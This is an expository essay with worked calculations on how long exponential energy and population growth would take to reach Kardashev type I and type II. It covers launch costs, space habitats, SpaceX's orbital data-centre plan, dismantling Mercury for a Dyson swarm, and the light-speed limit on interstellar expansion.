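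Better crops and indoor farming could raise these numbers, but indoor farms need power. A person eats about 121 watts' worth of food. If 1% of the lamplight became food, each person would need about 12,000 watts of light, five times the 2,400 watts a person now uses for everything. With both uses together, 10^16 watts could supply only about 700 billion people.

Power stations in orbit would not help much if they sent their electricity to Earth. Jones points out that beaming more energy to Earth warms it further, so the people or machines that use the power have to move into space too.

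### What it costs to reach space

The least energy needed to lift something from Earth's surface and send it away for good is the work done against gravity. For each kilogram this is

E = g × R = 9.81 × 6.37 × 10^6 = 62.5 million joules

where g is the acceleration due to gravity at the surface and R is Earth's radius. It equals the kinetic energy of a kilogram moving at escape speed, 11.2 kilometres a second. In household terms it is 17 kilowatt-hours, or less than $2 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Lifting a 70-kilogram person takes about as much energy as that person's share of world power use over three weeks.

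Rockets need far more energy than the minimum because they have to lift their own propellant. The ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres a second, the ratio is about 15, and the final mass includes the tanks and engines as well as the cargo. Starship, the largest rocket flown so far, burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes of cargo. That is 500 million joules per kilogram of cargo, about 15 times the minimum for low orbit, but energy accounts for very little of what customers pay today.

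The Space Shuttle cost around $1.5 billion a flight and could carry 27.5 tonnes to low orbit, which works out to about $54,500 a kilogram. In 2024 SpaceX listed a launch on its partly reusable Falcon 9 at about $70 million. That price is for a flight in which SpaceX recovers the booster, which limits the load to about 17.5 tonnes, so the cost is about $4,000 a kilogram. Dividing the same price by the rocket's maximum load of 22.8 tonnes gives $3,100, but the rocket can carry that much only if the booster is thrown away.

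The low launch costs quoted for Starship are targets. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in February 2022 that a flight would cost less than $10 million within two or three years, or about $100 a kilogram for 100 tonnes of cargo. Starship did not reach orbit until 28 September 2026, when it completed nearly two orbits despite losing one engine on each stage (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

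The next flight came much closer to full reuse. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that on 14 November the upper stage returned after about 22 and a half hours and the launch tower's arms caught it for the first time. It had released 26 satellites. Ground controllers diverted the booster to a splashdown offshore for safety reasons. Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026) notes that SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights. The company has therefore recovered both stages, but never on the same flight. A price near $100 a kilogram would also require flying the same vehicles many times with little repair between flights. To send heavy loads beyond low orbit, Starship will have to refuel in space, which no two ships have yet done.

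### Why emigration cannot relieve Earth

The world's population of 8.3 billion is growing by 0.83%, or about 69 million people, a year. Keeping it level by emigration from Earth would take roughly 190,000 departures a day (69 million / 365).

Airlines carry some 13 million passengers a day, so the number of travellers is not absurd in itself. The difficulty is carrying them by rocket. SpaceX has talked of carrying about 100 people on a Starship, which would mean 1,900 launches a day. These launches would burn about 700 million tonnes of methane a year, nearly a quarter of the world's natural gas consumption, using Nachtrieb and Smith's figure. If Earth's population were growing at the frontier rate, doubling every 25 years, 630,000 people would have to leave each day.

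Moving 69 million people off Earth each year would only stop its population from rising, and the United Nations expects the rise to end in the 2080s anyway. The people who stay could still use more power each, and the heat limit depends on total power. Each year's emigrants would also need new homes in places with no air.

### Why the number of founders matters so little

A settlement that can feed itself and build homes from local material grows through its own births. As with power use, the time N0 founders need to reach a population N is the number of doublings times the doubling time T:

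t = T × log2(N / N0)

A settlement with 100 times as many founders therefore needs log2(100) = 6.6 fewer doublings to reach any given population. The table shows how many years a settlement would need to match Earth's present population of 8.3 billion.

| Founders | Doublings needed | 25-year doubling | 35-year doubling | 70-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3 | 660 years | 920 years | 1,840 years |
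| 10,000 | 19.7 | 490 years | 690 years | 1,380 years |
| 1 million | 13.0 | 325 years | 455 years | 910 years |
| 100 million | 6.4 | 160 years | 225 years | 445 years |

With a population that doubles every 25 years, a settlement founded by a million people instead of 10,000 would reach a given size 166 years sooner. If a settlement of 10,000 doubled every 35 years instead of every 25, it would take about 200 years longer to grow to the same size, so a modest fall in the birth rate would cancel out a hundredfold increase in passengers.

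Continued migration has a similarly limited effect. If m people arrive every year, the population grows by γN + m a year, and the solution is

N(t) = (N0 + m/γ) × e^(γt) − m/γ

The last term hardly matters once the population is large, so a permanent stream of m migrants a year has the same effect as m/γ extra founders at the start. With a 25-year doubling time, γ is 0.0277 per year, so 10,000 arrivals a year are equivalent to 361,000 extra founders. A settlement that began with 10,000 people would reach a given large population only about 130 years sooner, even if the migration never stopped.

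These savings are small compared with a projection of a thousand years or more, though they would matter to the people alive at the time. The formula also assumes that the founding population can start growing at once. A hundred people could not make their own computer chips or medicines, and a few thousand probably couldn't either. Cheap launch would make a real difference here, because settlers could import light, complicated goods for generations while making the heavy ones themselves.

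### What O'Neill's settlements needed besides rockets

In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people live in large rotating habitats in free space, built mostly from lunar material. A NASA summer study developed the idea in 1975. The study's best-known design is a wheel 1.8 kilometres across that would turn once a minute and house 10,000 people.

The wheel and its shielding come to about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per resident, nearly all of it rock and slag to stop radiation. Launching that from Earth would take 100,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. It would cost $4 billion per resident at $4,000 a kilogram, and still $100 million at $100 a kilogram. The NASA study therefore planned to mine the Moon and throw the material into space with an electromagnetic catapult. Escaping the Moon takes 2.8 million joules per kilogram, while escaping Earth takes 22 times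 as much, and the Moon has no air to slow the load. Asteroids are another source, and some contain the water and carbon that lunar rock mostly lacks.

The main asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, enough to build homes for 2.4 quadrillion people at 1,000 tonnes per person. That is 18 doublings above today's population. The Sun's output could support far more people at 2,400 watts each, but housing them all at the same mass per person would take nearly 90 times the mass of Jupiter. A Type II civilization would therefore need much lighter habitats or much more power per person, most of it presumably for machines.

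Recycling is just as necessary. A person needs about 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, not counting water for washing. Shipping all of it from Earth would cost $7 million a year per resident at today's launch prices and $180,000 at $100 a kilogram. The International Space Station now recovers 98% of its water, but its crews depend on food from Earth. In the longest attempt to seal people in with their own farm, eight people lived in Biosphere 2 in Arizona from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell from 21% to about 14% of the air, and the operators had to pump more in. Nobody has shown that a closed habitat can feed its residents and keep its air breathable for decades, and this seems a more serious obstacle than the price of launch.

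Power is the easiest of the three, because sunlight near Earth's orbit carries 1,360 watts per square metre and the sun never sets in free space. Each resident needs 9 square metres of panels that convert a fifth of the light to supply 2,400 watts. Growing food at 1% efficiency requires another 9 square metres of sunlight. Power and food together take 24,000 watts of sunlight per person, ten times the power a person uses now. At the present food efficiency, crops alone would need about 900 square metres per person.

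O'Neill expected the settlers to support themselves by building solar power satellites and selling the electricity to Earth. Those sales could finance the start of settlement, but the amount of heat Earth can absorb would limit them. Jones likewise expects people to first occupy near-Earth space for immediate military and economic gains, and thinks the limits to growth on Earth will play little part.

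### SpaceX's application to build toward type II

The largest such venture now proposed would have no residents. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application's first page, which describes the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The immediate purpose, according to the part of the application quoted in Fortune (2026), is to meet artificial intelligence's demand for computing.

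The plan depends on cheap launch. SpaceX writes in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, that vehicles like Starship can put "millions of tons" a year into orbit "when launching at rate". This is a forecast, made six months before Starship first reached orbit. In the application's example, as Converge Digest reports it, launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts a year. At a million tonnes a year, the rockets would take ten years to lift the mass of one of NASA's wheel-shaped habitats for 10,000 people.

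The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, half of the million by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Launching the second half between 2038 and 2040 would mean about 680 satellites a day. The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would damage astronomy, and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, called for a review of how so many launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere. The FCC held that such effects were outside its jurisdiction.

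The full constellation would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is 0.6% of current world power use, and it would have to double 52 times to match the Sun's output. Reaching even type I would take 100,000 years at a constant 100 gigawatts added per year.

Low orbit also limits how much power collectors can gather. A complete shell of them at 2,000 kilometres would intercept 3.0 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, only 1.7 times what already reaches Earth. Nor would low orbit fully avoid the heat limit. From 700 kilometres up, Earth fills 28% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send 28% of its waste heat back down. Engineers could reduce that share by turning the radiators edge-on to the planet, and at the Moon's distance it is below 0.01% even without doing so. More sunlight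 is also available farther out. Jones calculates that a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit, facing the Sun, would catch 3,640 times as much as Earth does. That is still 19 doublings below type II, which needs collectors in orbit around the Sun.

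## How long it takes to reach type I and type II

Collectors in orbit around the Sun would free humanity from Earth's heat limit. The date of reaching type II would then depend on how fast power use grew and whether anyone could build the collectors in time. Growth is easier to calculate. If each person keeps using 2,400 watts, power use doubles whenever the population does, and the time to reach any level is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings from today's 20 terawatts.

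| Power use | People at 2,400 watts each | Doublings | 25-year doubling | 35-year doubling | 70-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (10^16 watts) | 4.2 trillion | 9.0 | 225 years | 315 years | 630 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 72 trillion | 13.1 | 330 years | 460 years | 920 years |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 1.6 × 10^20 | 34.2 | 850 years | 1,200 years | 2,390 years |
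| Type II (the Sun's whole output) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 44.1 | 1,100 years | 1,540 years | 3,090 years |

Starting from 2026, the fastest-growing of these populations reaches type I around 2250 and type II around 3130. The slowest-growing reaches type I around 2650 and type II around 5110.

### Trading people for watts

At present power use per person, the Sun could support 1.6 × 10^23 people, or 19 trillion for every person now alive. This figure is generous because it assumes that people can use every watt of sunlight. A habitat's panels and farms would need 24,000 watts of sunlight for each resident, and at that rate the Sun could support only a tenth as many people.

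Jones reaches a lower number by scaling up from Earth. The Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth receives, so a Dyson swarm (a vast number of separate collectors and habitats around the Sun) could support about 2 billion times as many people as Earth. If Earth's limit were a trillion people, every 500 of them would have enough descendants to fill another Earth by the time the swarm was full. The table compares these assumptions with two others based on Jones's range of efficiencies for growing food.

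| Sunlight per person | Assumption | People the Sun could support | 25-year doubling | 70-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million watts | Food production as wasteful as today's | 3 × 10^20 | 880 years | 2,460 years |
| 174,000 watts | A trillion people share Earth's sunlight | 2 × 10^21 | 950 years | 2,660 years |
| 24,000 watts | Panels at 20%, food at 1% | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1,020 years | 2,860 years |
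| 2,400 watts | Today's power use, with no losses | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1,100 years | 3,090 years |
| 1,200 watts | Food alone, at 10% | 3 × 10^23 | 1,130 years | 3,160 years |

The population in the last row is a thousand times that in the first, but a population that doubles every 25 years reaches it only 250 years later.

Power per person may also keep rising. If power per person and population each grow by 1% a year, total power grows by 2% a year and reaches type II in about 1,540 years, as in the 35-year column. Each would double 22 times, making up the 44 doublings in total power. There would then be about 4 × 10^16 people, each using 10 billion watts.

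In principle, a society could reach type II without population growth. If the population stayed at the United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion, each person would use 3.7 × 10^16 watts at type II, nearly four times the type I level for a whole planet. It is hard to imagine what one person would do with so much power, so in a type II society with few people, machines would presumably do nearly everything and use most of the power.

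### Why published dates differ

Jones gives 779 years to type II at 2.8% growth, about three centuries less than the 1,100 years above for the same growth rate, because Jones starts when people already use all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reaching that point from today takes another 13.1 doublings, or about 330 years at that rate. Adding these doublings to Jones's times for 2.2% and 1.1% growth raises them from 989 and 1,967 years to about 1,410 and 2,800.

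Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that humanity would reach type I in 2260 and type II in 3140 if energy use grows 2.6% a year. They set type II at 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. Setting it at the Sun's full output would add about 50 years. The growth rate matters more. The 2.6% rate describes energy use from 1850 to 2015, but they found that 2.0% fits the last 40 years of that period better. At 2.0%, type II would come about 340 years later.

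Even for a single period, the past growth rate depends on how it is calculated. *2060* gives 2.43% a year for 1965–2020, and Gurovich gives 2.01% for 1965–2024. Different years and accounting rules explain part of the gap, but the method of averaging probably explains more. Gurovich's values for the first and last years, 4.95 and 20.16 terawatts, imply average growth of 2.4%. His 2.01% is lower because it comes from a fitted curve that gives more weight to recent decades, when energy use was higher and growth was slower. Type II is about 1,280 years away at 2.4% and 1,520 years away at 2.0%, so choosing between two reasonable averages of the same data changes the date by 240 years.

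Ordinary booms and recessions affect a long projection much less than a lasting change in average growth does. Gurovich finds that good and bad years cluster, with a correlation of 0.35 between one year's growth and the next, and that energy use fell in 2009 and 2020. If annual growth varied by about two percentage points around an average of 2%, with that much clustering, these swings would typically move the date of type II by only 60 years or so.

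*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* allows for such a change by giving three cases, in which type II arrives in 2873, 3652 or 21272. The time between types I and II implies growth rates of 3.6%, 1.9% and 0.16% a year, respectively. A range of about 18,000 years isn't much use for planning, but it probably reflects what is known more fairly than a single date would.

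In *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), Jiang, Feng and colleagues dropped the assumption that all energy use grows at one constant rate. In their model, fossil fuel use rises until 2030, then falls at an accelerating pace to meet international carbon emissions targets, reaching 1% of its peak by 2050. Nuclear power and renewable energy still grow exponentially, by 2.47% and 2.17% a year, and humanity reaches type I in 2371.

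Those figures imply that nuclear and renewable sources would supply only about 7 terawatts in 2050, roughly a third of the world's present energy use. The forecast therefore has energy use falling steeply over the next quarter of a century, then growing steadily for more than three centuries. Without that fall, growth of 2.3% a year from today's 20 terawatts would reach type I around 2300, only about 70 years sooner. Jiang and colleagues think their date may be too early, because 2.47% is an ambitious rate for nuclear power.

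The same paper cites the physicist Michio Kaku's estimate that at about 3% growth humanity will reach type I in 100–200 years and type II in perhaps a few thousand. Constant growth of 3% would take about 210 years to reach type I and 1,030 to reach type II, so Kaku's estimate for type II must assume that growth slows.

A newer forecast, *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), contains a mistake. It predicts type I in 2271 for a threshold of 2.03 × 10^17 watts and nuclear growth of 1.57% a year. At the same growth rate, its table has humanity reaching the much lower threshold of 10^16 watts in 2636. Growing power use cannot pass the higher threshold 365 years before the lower one. Jiang and Das attribute the earlier date to a higher growth rate, but the two rows have the same rate. In their formula for renewable energy, output grows by about 4% a year and reaches 10^16 watts around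 2256 and 2.03 × 10^17 watts around 2331. Their date for type II, between 3200 and 3500, doesn't come from the energy model, and they acknowledge that they have no full theoretical basis for projecting that transition.

Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, make a simpler calculation that starts from 17 terawatts in 2010 and assumes 2% annual growth. After 466 years, humanity would use as much power as all the sunlight falling on Earth provides, and after 1,533 years it would use as much as the Sun's whole output.

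| Source | Annual growth | Type I threshold (watts) | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner's rate, in Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 7% | 10^16 | 2080 | 2420 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 2.6% | 10^16 | 2260 | 3140 |
| Jiang and Das | Varies by energy source | 2.03 × 10^17 | 2271 | 3200–3500 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.2–2.5% after 2050 | 10^16 | 2371 | No date |
| *Energy, incessant obsolescence*, middle case | About 1.9% | 2.1 × 10^16 | 2390 | 3652 |
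| Dutil and Dumas | 2% | 1.74 × 10^17 | 2476 | 3543 |
| Gurovich, exponential fit | 2.01% | No date calculated | No date | 3547 |

Apart from the row for von Hoerner's rate, the dates for type II fall within about 500 years of each other. This agreement is weak evidence for the dates, because nearly all of these papers extrapolate the same energy record with the same formula. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also fitted a logistic curve that levels off at 6.3 × 10^13 watts, about three times present use. This curve fits the past adequately but never reaches type I. They chose its ceiling arbitrarily and offer it only as an illustration, but the historical data can't rule it out.

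### Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation

Nachtrieb and Smith turn the whole subject into one short formula. If energy demand starts at D0 and grows at a rate r, it equals a fixed supply S when D0 × e^(rt) = S. Taking logarithms gives

t = k / r, where k = ln(S / D0)

The number k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a limit to the starting demand, and dividing it by 0.693 gives the number of doublings needed to reach that limit. For a starting demand of 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts, k is 9.1 if the limit is all the sunlight that reaches Earth and 30.6 if it is the Sun's whole output.

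A stock of fuel needs a slightly different calculation, since what matters is the total that people have burned. Adding up the demand over t years gives

Q = (D0 / r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

Setting Q equal to the stock R gives k = ln(rR / D0 + 1). The largest stock on Earth is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium could release 1.58 × 10^13 exajoules, more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. At today's rate of energy use, it would last 25 billion years.

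The table applies their values of k to five growth rates.

| Limit | k | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 years | 610 years | 300 years | 91 years | 61 years |
| Waste heat boils water at Earth's surface | 10.0 | 1,000 years | 670 years | 330 years | 100 years | 67 years |
| Deuterium runs out | 19.3–22.0 | 1,930 years | 1,310 years | 680 years | 216 years | 147 years |
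| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 years | 2,040 years | 1,020 years | 306 years | 204 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate a limit set by the speed of light, which comes after type II. The deuterium row best illustrates their argument, because growth of 1% a year shortens 25 billion years to less than two thousand years.

That row can't describe events on Earth, though. Under 15% growth, waste heat would boil the oceans decades before the deuterium ran out. By the time it ran out, people would be using 7.5 × 10^22 watts, about 430,000 times the power Earth receives from sunlight. The paper also simulates demand from artificial intelligence (AI) growing by 15% a year and other demand by 2%. In that simulation, solar panels cover Earth's land around 2100, and deuterium runs out around 2200. The simulation leaves out the heat limit, although the paper derives it.

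In the headline scenario, AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. Time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so this cuts every wait to about a fifth. Type II would be 204 years away instead of 1,020. Nachtrieb and Smith describe a collapse from millennia to decades, but only the time to reach the limits on Earth falls to decades, and their comparison starts from Kardashev's 1% growth rate. More than two-thirds of the reduction in the time to type II, from 3,060 years to 204, comes from replacing 1% with 3% rather than from AI.

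### Can growth of 15% last?

The 15% figure comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who report that AI's electricity use grew by 12.7% a year from 2015 and by 15% a year over the latest five years. Both figures are based on a chart of the capacity of all data centres, so they include a good deal of computing that isn't AI.

The calculation applies this rate to all the energy people use, from the first year. A fairer calculation would start with data centres alone. The world uses roughly 3.5 terawatts of electricity, and AI's 1.5% share is about 0.05 terawatts. If that grew by 15% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 240 years. Starting from all energy use therefore shortens the estimate by only 40 years, and the result depends almost entirely on whether 15% growth can continue.

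That would take about 50 doublings at 4.6 years each, and the record since 2015 covers fewer than two. If electricity use outside data centres grew by 2–3% a year, data centres would overtake it in the late 2050s, somewhat later than the paper's date of 2050. After that, sustaining 15% growth would require the world's whole electricity system to double every 4.6 years, so at any time half of all power stations would be less than five years old.

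Von Hoerner's forecast shows how such a projection can fail. His 7% was also a real growth rate, but it came from Western economies during an unusually strong period. Over the 40 years from 1975, it would have multiplied energy use by 16. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that energy use grew by 2.0% a year over those years, which multiplied it by 2.2, so von Hoerner's rate would have overestimated energy use in 2015 about sevenfold.

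Nachtrieb and Smith list several brakes of their own:

- Higher electricity prices would make AI services less profitable and slow construction.
- Better chips and software would do the same work with less power.
- Companies are shifting from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task.
- Developers may run out of good human-written training text by 2032.

Price seems the most reliable of these over the long run. Efficiency often makes a service cheaper and so increases its use, and a shortage of text needn't stop companies from running existing models more often. But no industry can sustain 15% growth in its power purchases if its revenue grows more slowly than its electricity bill.

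Growth of 15% cannot be ruled out. Nachtrieb and Smith treat the rate as an input, and their formula holds for any value. An economy in which machines built more machines, and the power stations to run them, might grow that fast for a long time, because neither human births nor wages would limit it. Today's data centres are not such an economy, because people still build them and other people want the same land and electricity.

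### Matter for a Dyson swarm

In his 1960 paper proposing a search for such structures around other stars, Dyson treated matter and energy as the two limits on an expanding society. For the solar system, he took these to be the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's output, and he argued that using them was not absurd. At 1% growth a year, population and industry would expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would be two to three metres thick, enough for homes and machinery. Jones traces the idea of such structures to the novelist Olaf Stapledon in the 1930s.

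Dyson's figures show that a shell could be built from Jupiter, but not that it could be built as fast as demand for energy grows. If a society's power use has always grown at a rate γ, it has used as much energy in total as it would use in 1/γ years at its current rate. At 1% growth, that is 100 years' worth. By the time such a society reached type II, it would have used 100 years of the Sun's output for all purposes, far short of the 800 years' worth needed to take Jupiter apart. At the frontier rate, with a doubling every 25 years, the total would be only 36 years' worth. Demand would therefore reach the Sun's full output well before the shell was finished.

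Mercury is a much easier source. The energy that holds a uniform sphere together is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For Mercury this is 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. The planet also orbits close to the Sun, where collectors receive the most light.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a scheme for taking Mercury apart as a first step towards sending probes to other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform. Living things already copy themselves from raw materials; a one-gram acorn, for example, builds a tree that makes more acorns. On these assumptions, the size of a project is no obstacle in itself, as long as there is energy and the machines can make more machines.

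In this scheme, robots mine Mercury and launch the material, other machines turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors send back power for more mining. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong assumes that half the planet is usable, mainly as iron and oxygen. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that half would be about half a millimetre thick. Most of it would be mirrors that focus sunlight on a smaller number of power stations. Armstrong calls dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, since anyone with much lighter materials would not need a whole planet.

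Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm would take 31 years. Space.com's *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* describes an earlier version of the plan that allowed roughly 50. Because the growth is exponential, most of the dismantling would happen near the end. Even if the project began with all the power humanity uses today, its power would have to double every eight months to reach the Sun's output in 31 years.

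Heat is a serious difficulty, as the title of thequantummilkman's essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests. Suppose that a tenth of the launch energy ends up as heat in the ground, and that the machines can work on a surface at 1,000 K (about 730 °C). Mercury's surface covers 7.5 × 10^13 square metres, so at that temperature the planet radiates

5.67 × 10^-8 × 1,000^4 × 7.5 × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^18 watts

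Getting rid of 1.8 × 10^29 joules at this rate takes about 1,350 years. Doing most of the work in a single year would heat the surface to around 5,000 K, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun. With those losses, the project could go only as fast as Mercury shed heat, and a population that doubles every 25 years would need the whole swarm in less time than the project would take.

Launchers that wasted only 1% of their energy, instead of 10%, would cut the time to about 135 years. Thinner collectors would help even more. Half of Mercury's mass spread over the sphere comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. Foil at 0.1 kilograms per square metre would need only 2.5% of the planet, even with half of the mined rock discarded, and Mercury could shed the heat in about 60 years with the 10% loss. Builders could also use asteroids, whose weak gravity means that launching takes little energy.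 The 31-year figure therefore looks much too short for the heavy mirrors, but a few centuries seems enough for a light swarm if self-copying machines work.

### Whether people or machines set the pace

Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and published designs differ greatly in speed. In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory, and the engineer Robert Freitas designed a fusion-powered starship that could copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg report that the starship would take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. A factory that didn't need fuel for a starship should be faster.

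| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's starship | 500 years | 22,000 years |
| A slowly growing population | 70 years | 3,090 years |
| World power use at 2% a year | 35 years | 1,540 years |
| A frontier population | 25 years | 1,100 years |
| Data centres at 15% a year | 4.6 years | 204 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's machines | 8 months or less | 31 years |

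The birth rate would determine when people filled the solar system if machines doubled faster than people. If machines doubled more slowly, the supply of power and habitats would hold the population back, and the human columns in the timeline would underestimate the time needed. Even an industry that grows more slowly than the Mercury scheme can outpace a frontier population if it doubles in less than 25 years, has enough material and can get rid of its heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite Armstrong and Sandberg's work to support the view that 1,000 years could be enough to build a swarm.

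With fast machines, power use could reach type II centuries before the population filled the available space. Suppose the machines completed a swarm in 2300, and the population had doubled every 25 years until then. The population would then be about 17 trillion, and each person's share of the Sun's output would be 2.3 × 10^13 watts, slightly more than all of humanity uses today. The population would have to double about 33 more times, over more than 800 years, to bring that share down to 2,400 watts.

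Housing that many people would be harder than supplying their power, since O'Neill-type habitats at 1,000 tonnes per resident would take many times the mass of Jupiter. Venus, Mars and Mercury together have a mass of 5.8 × 10^24 kilograms, enough to house 5.8 × 10^18 people. A population that doubled every 25 years would reach this number in about 735 years. Larger habitats could spread their shielding over more people, and each tenfold saving in mass per person would allow another 83 years of growth. Without such savings, the population would run out of building material about 370 years before it was large enough to use all the Sun's light at 2,400 watts per person. When the material ran out, each person's share of the Sun's output would be 66 million watts.

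## Where light speed ends exponential growth

Once people use all the Sun's light, further growth needs other stars. There are plenty of them, but no ship can travel to them faster than light. A population that keeps doubling at a fixed interval needs territory that doubles at the same rate, so the edge of that territory has to move faster every year.

### How fast the edge has to move

Suppose that stars are evenly scattered and that people fill every star inside a sphere of radius R around the Sun. The sphere's volume is V = (4/3)πR³. If the number of people per star stays the same, a population growing at a rate γ needs a volume that grows at the same rate:

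dV/dt = γV

The volume grows because its surface moves outwards, so dV/dt also equals the surface area multiplied by the speed of the surface, or 4πR² × dR/dt. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by 4πR² gives

dR/dt = γR/3

The edge of the settled region, called the settlement front, therefore has to speed up in proportion to its distance from the Sun. Let v be the highest average speed the front can keep up, including stops. Exponential growth ends when the required speed reaches v, which happens at

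R = 3v/γ

Since γ is 0.693 divided by the doubling time T, R = 4.33 × v × T. The limit is the distance the front can travel in 4.33 doubling times. Neither the number of stars per cubic light year nor the starting population affects this distance.

For a population that doubles every 25 years, the limit is 108 light years. Applying γ to the radius instead of the volume is an easy mistake. It drops the factor of 3 and puts the limit at 36 light years, in a sphere with one twenty-seventh of the stars.

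The table gives the limit in light years for the three reference rates and for fronts moving at the speed of light (c), 0.1c and 0.01c.

| Doubling time | Front at c | Front at 0.1c | Front at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 108 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 35 years | 151 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 70 years | 303 | 30 | 3.0 |

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away. With a front moving at 0.01c, all three limits are closer than that, so growth at these rates ends before the front reaches another star. Settlers could still reach other stars at that speed, but too slowly to keep the total population doubling at the same rate. For the limit to lie beyond Proxima, the front would have to average at least 0.04c if the population doubles every 25 years, or 0.014c if it doubles every 70.

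### How many stars, and how soon

Mullan and Haqq-Misra take the density of stars near the Sun as 0.14 per cubic parsec, or about one star for every 250 cubic light years. Multiplying this density by the volume of the sphere gives the number of stars inside the limit. If each star supports as many people as the Sun, the time from type II to the limit is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of stars.

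| Doubling time | Stars inside, front at c | Years after type II | Stars inside, front at 0.1c | Years after type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 21,000 | 360 | 21 | 110 |
| 35 years | 59,000 | 550 | 59 | 210 |
| 70 years | 470,000 | 1,320 | 470 | 620 |

If the front moves at light speed, the population that doubles every 25 years reaches the limit around the year 3490, and the one that doubles every 70 years around 6430. For a front moving at a fraction β of light speed, Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that the date shifts by (3/γ) × ln β years. With β = 0.1 and a 25-year doubling time, the population reaches the limit 250 years earlier, as in the table.

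These dates are a little too late because most stars are dimmer than the Sun. If the Milky Way's 10^37 watts come from 200 billion stars, the average star emits 5 × 10^25 watts, an eighth of the Sun's output. Using that average removes three doublings from every entry.

A much bigger problem is that other stars would have to fill up as fast as the growing population needed room, and emigrants from the Sun could not fill them. A full Dyson swarm whose residents still doubled every 25 years would gain 4.4 × 10^21 people beyond its capacity each year. Accelerating just their bodies to 0.01c, at 70 kilograms each, would take about 110 times the Sun's output. Growth at other stars would therefore have to come mostly from births there. At this rate, a million founders would need about 1,430 years to fill a star like the Sun, so a star that had to be full by 3490 would need its founders by about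 2060. The real population would almost certainly fall behind exponential growth well before the light-speed limit forced it to.

Ships could leave before the population reaches type II, which in principle relaxes the limit a little. The formula assumes that the front moves only as fast as people need room, but an early front could be far out by then. The gain is limited because t years after the first departure, nobody can be farther away than vt. If a front had left at light speed in 2026, a population doubling every 25 years would outgrow all the stars within reach around 3760, about 270 years later than the date above. At 0.01c, the same head start would allow at most 120 years of growth beyond type II. Both figures assume that people are spread evenly over all the stars inside the front, which the energy cost of moving them rules out.

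### Published versions of the limit

The argument had appeared in print by 1975, when von Hoerner credited it in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* to a private remark by Frank Drake, a fellow radio astronomer. Von Hoerner imagined a civilisation with perfect technology that travels at almost the speed of light and grows by 2% a year. He assumed that its volume grows at the same rate and its edge moves at c, and found a limiting radius of 150 light years, which he rounded to 50 parsecs. He called this "an amazingly small limit", at least for an astronomer.

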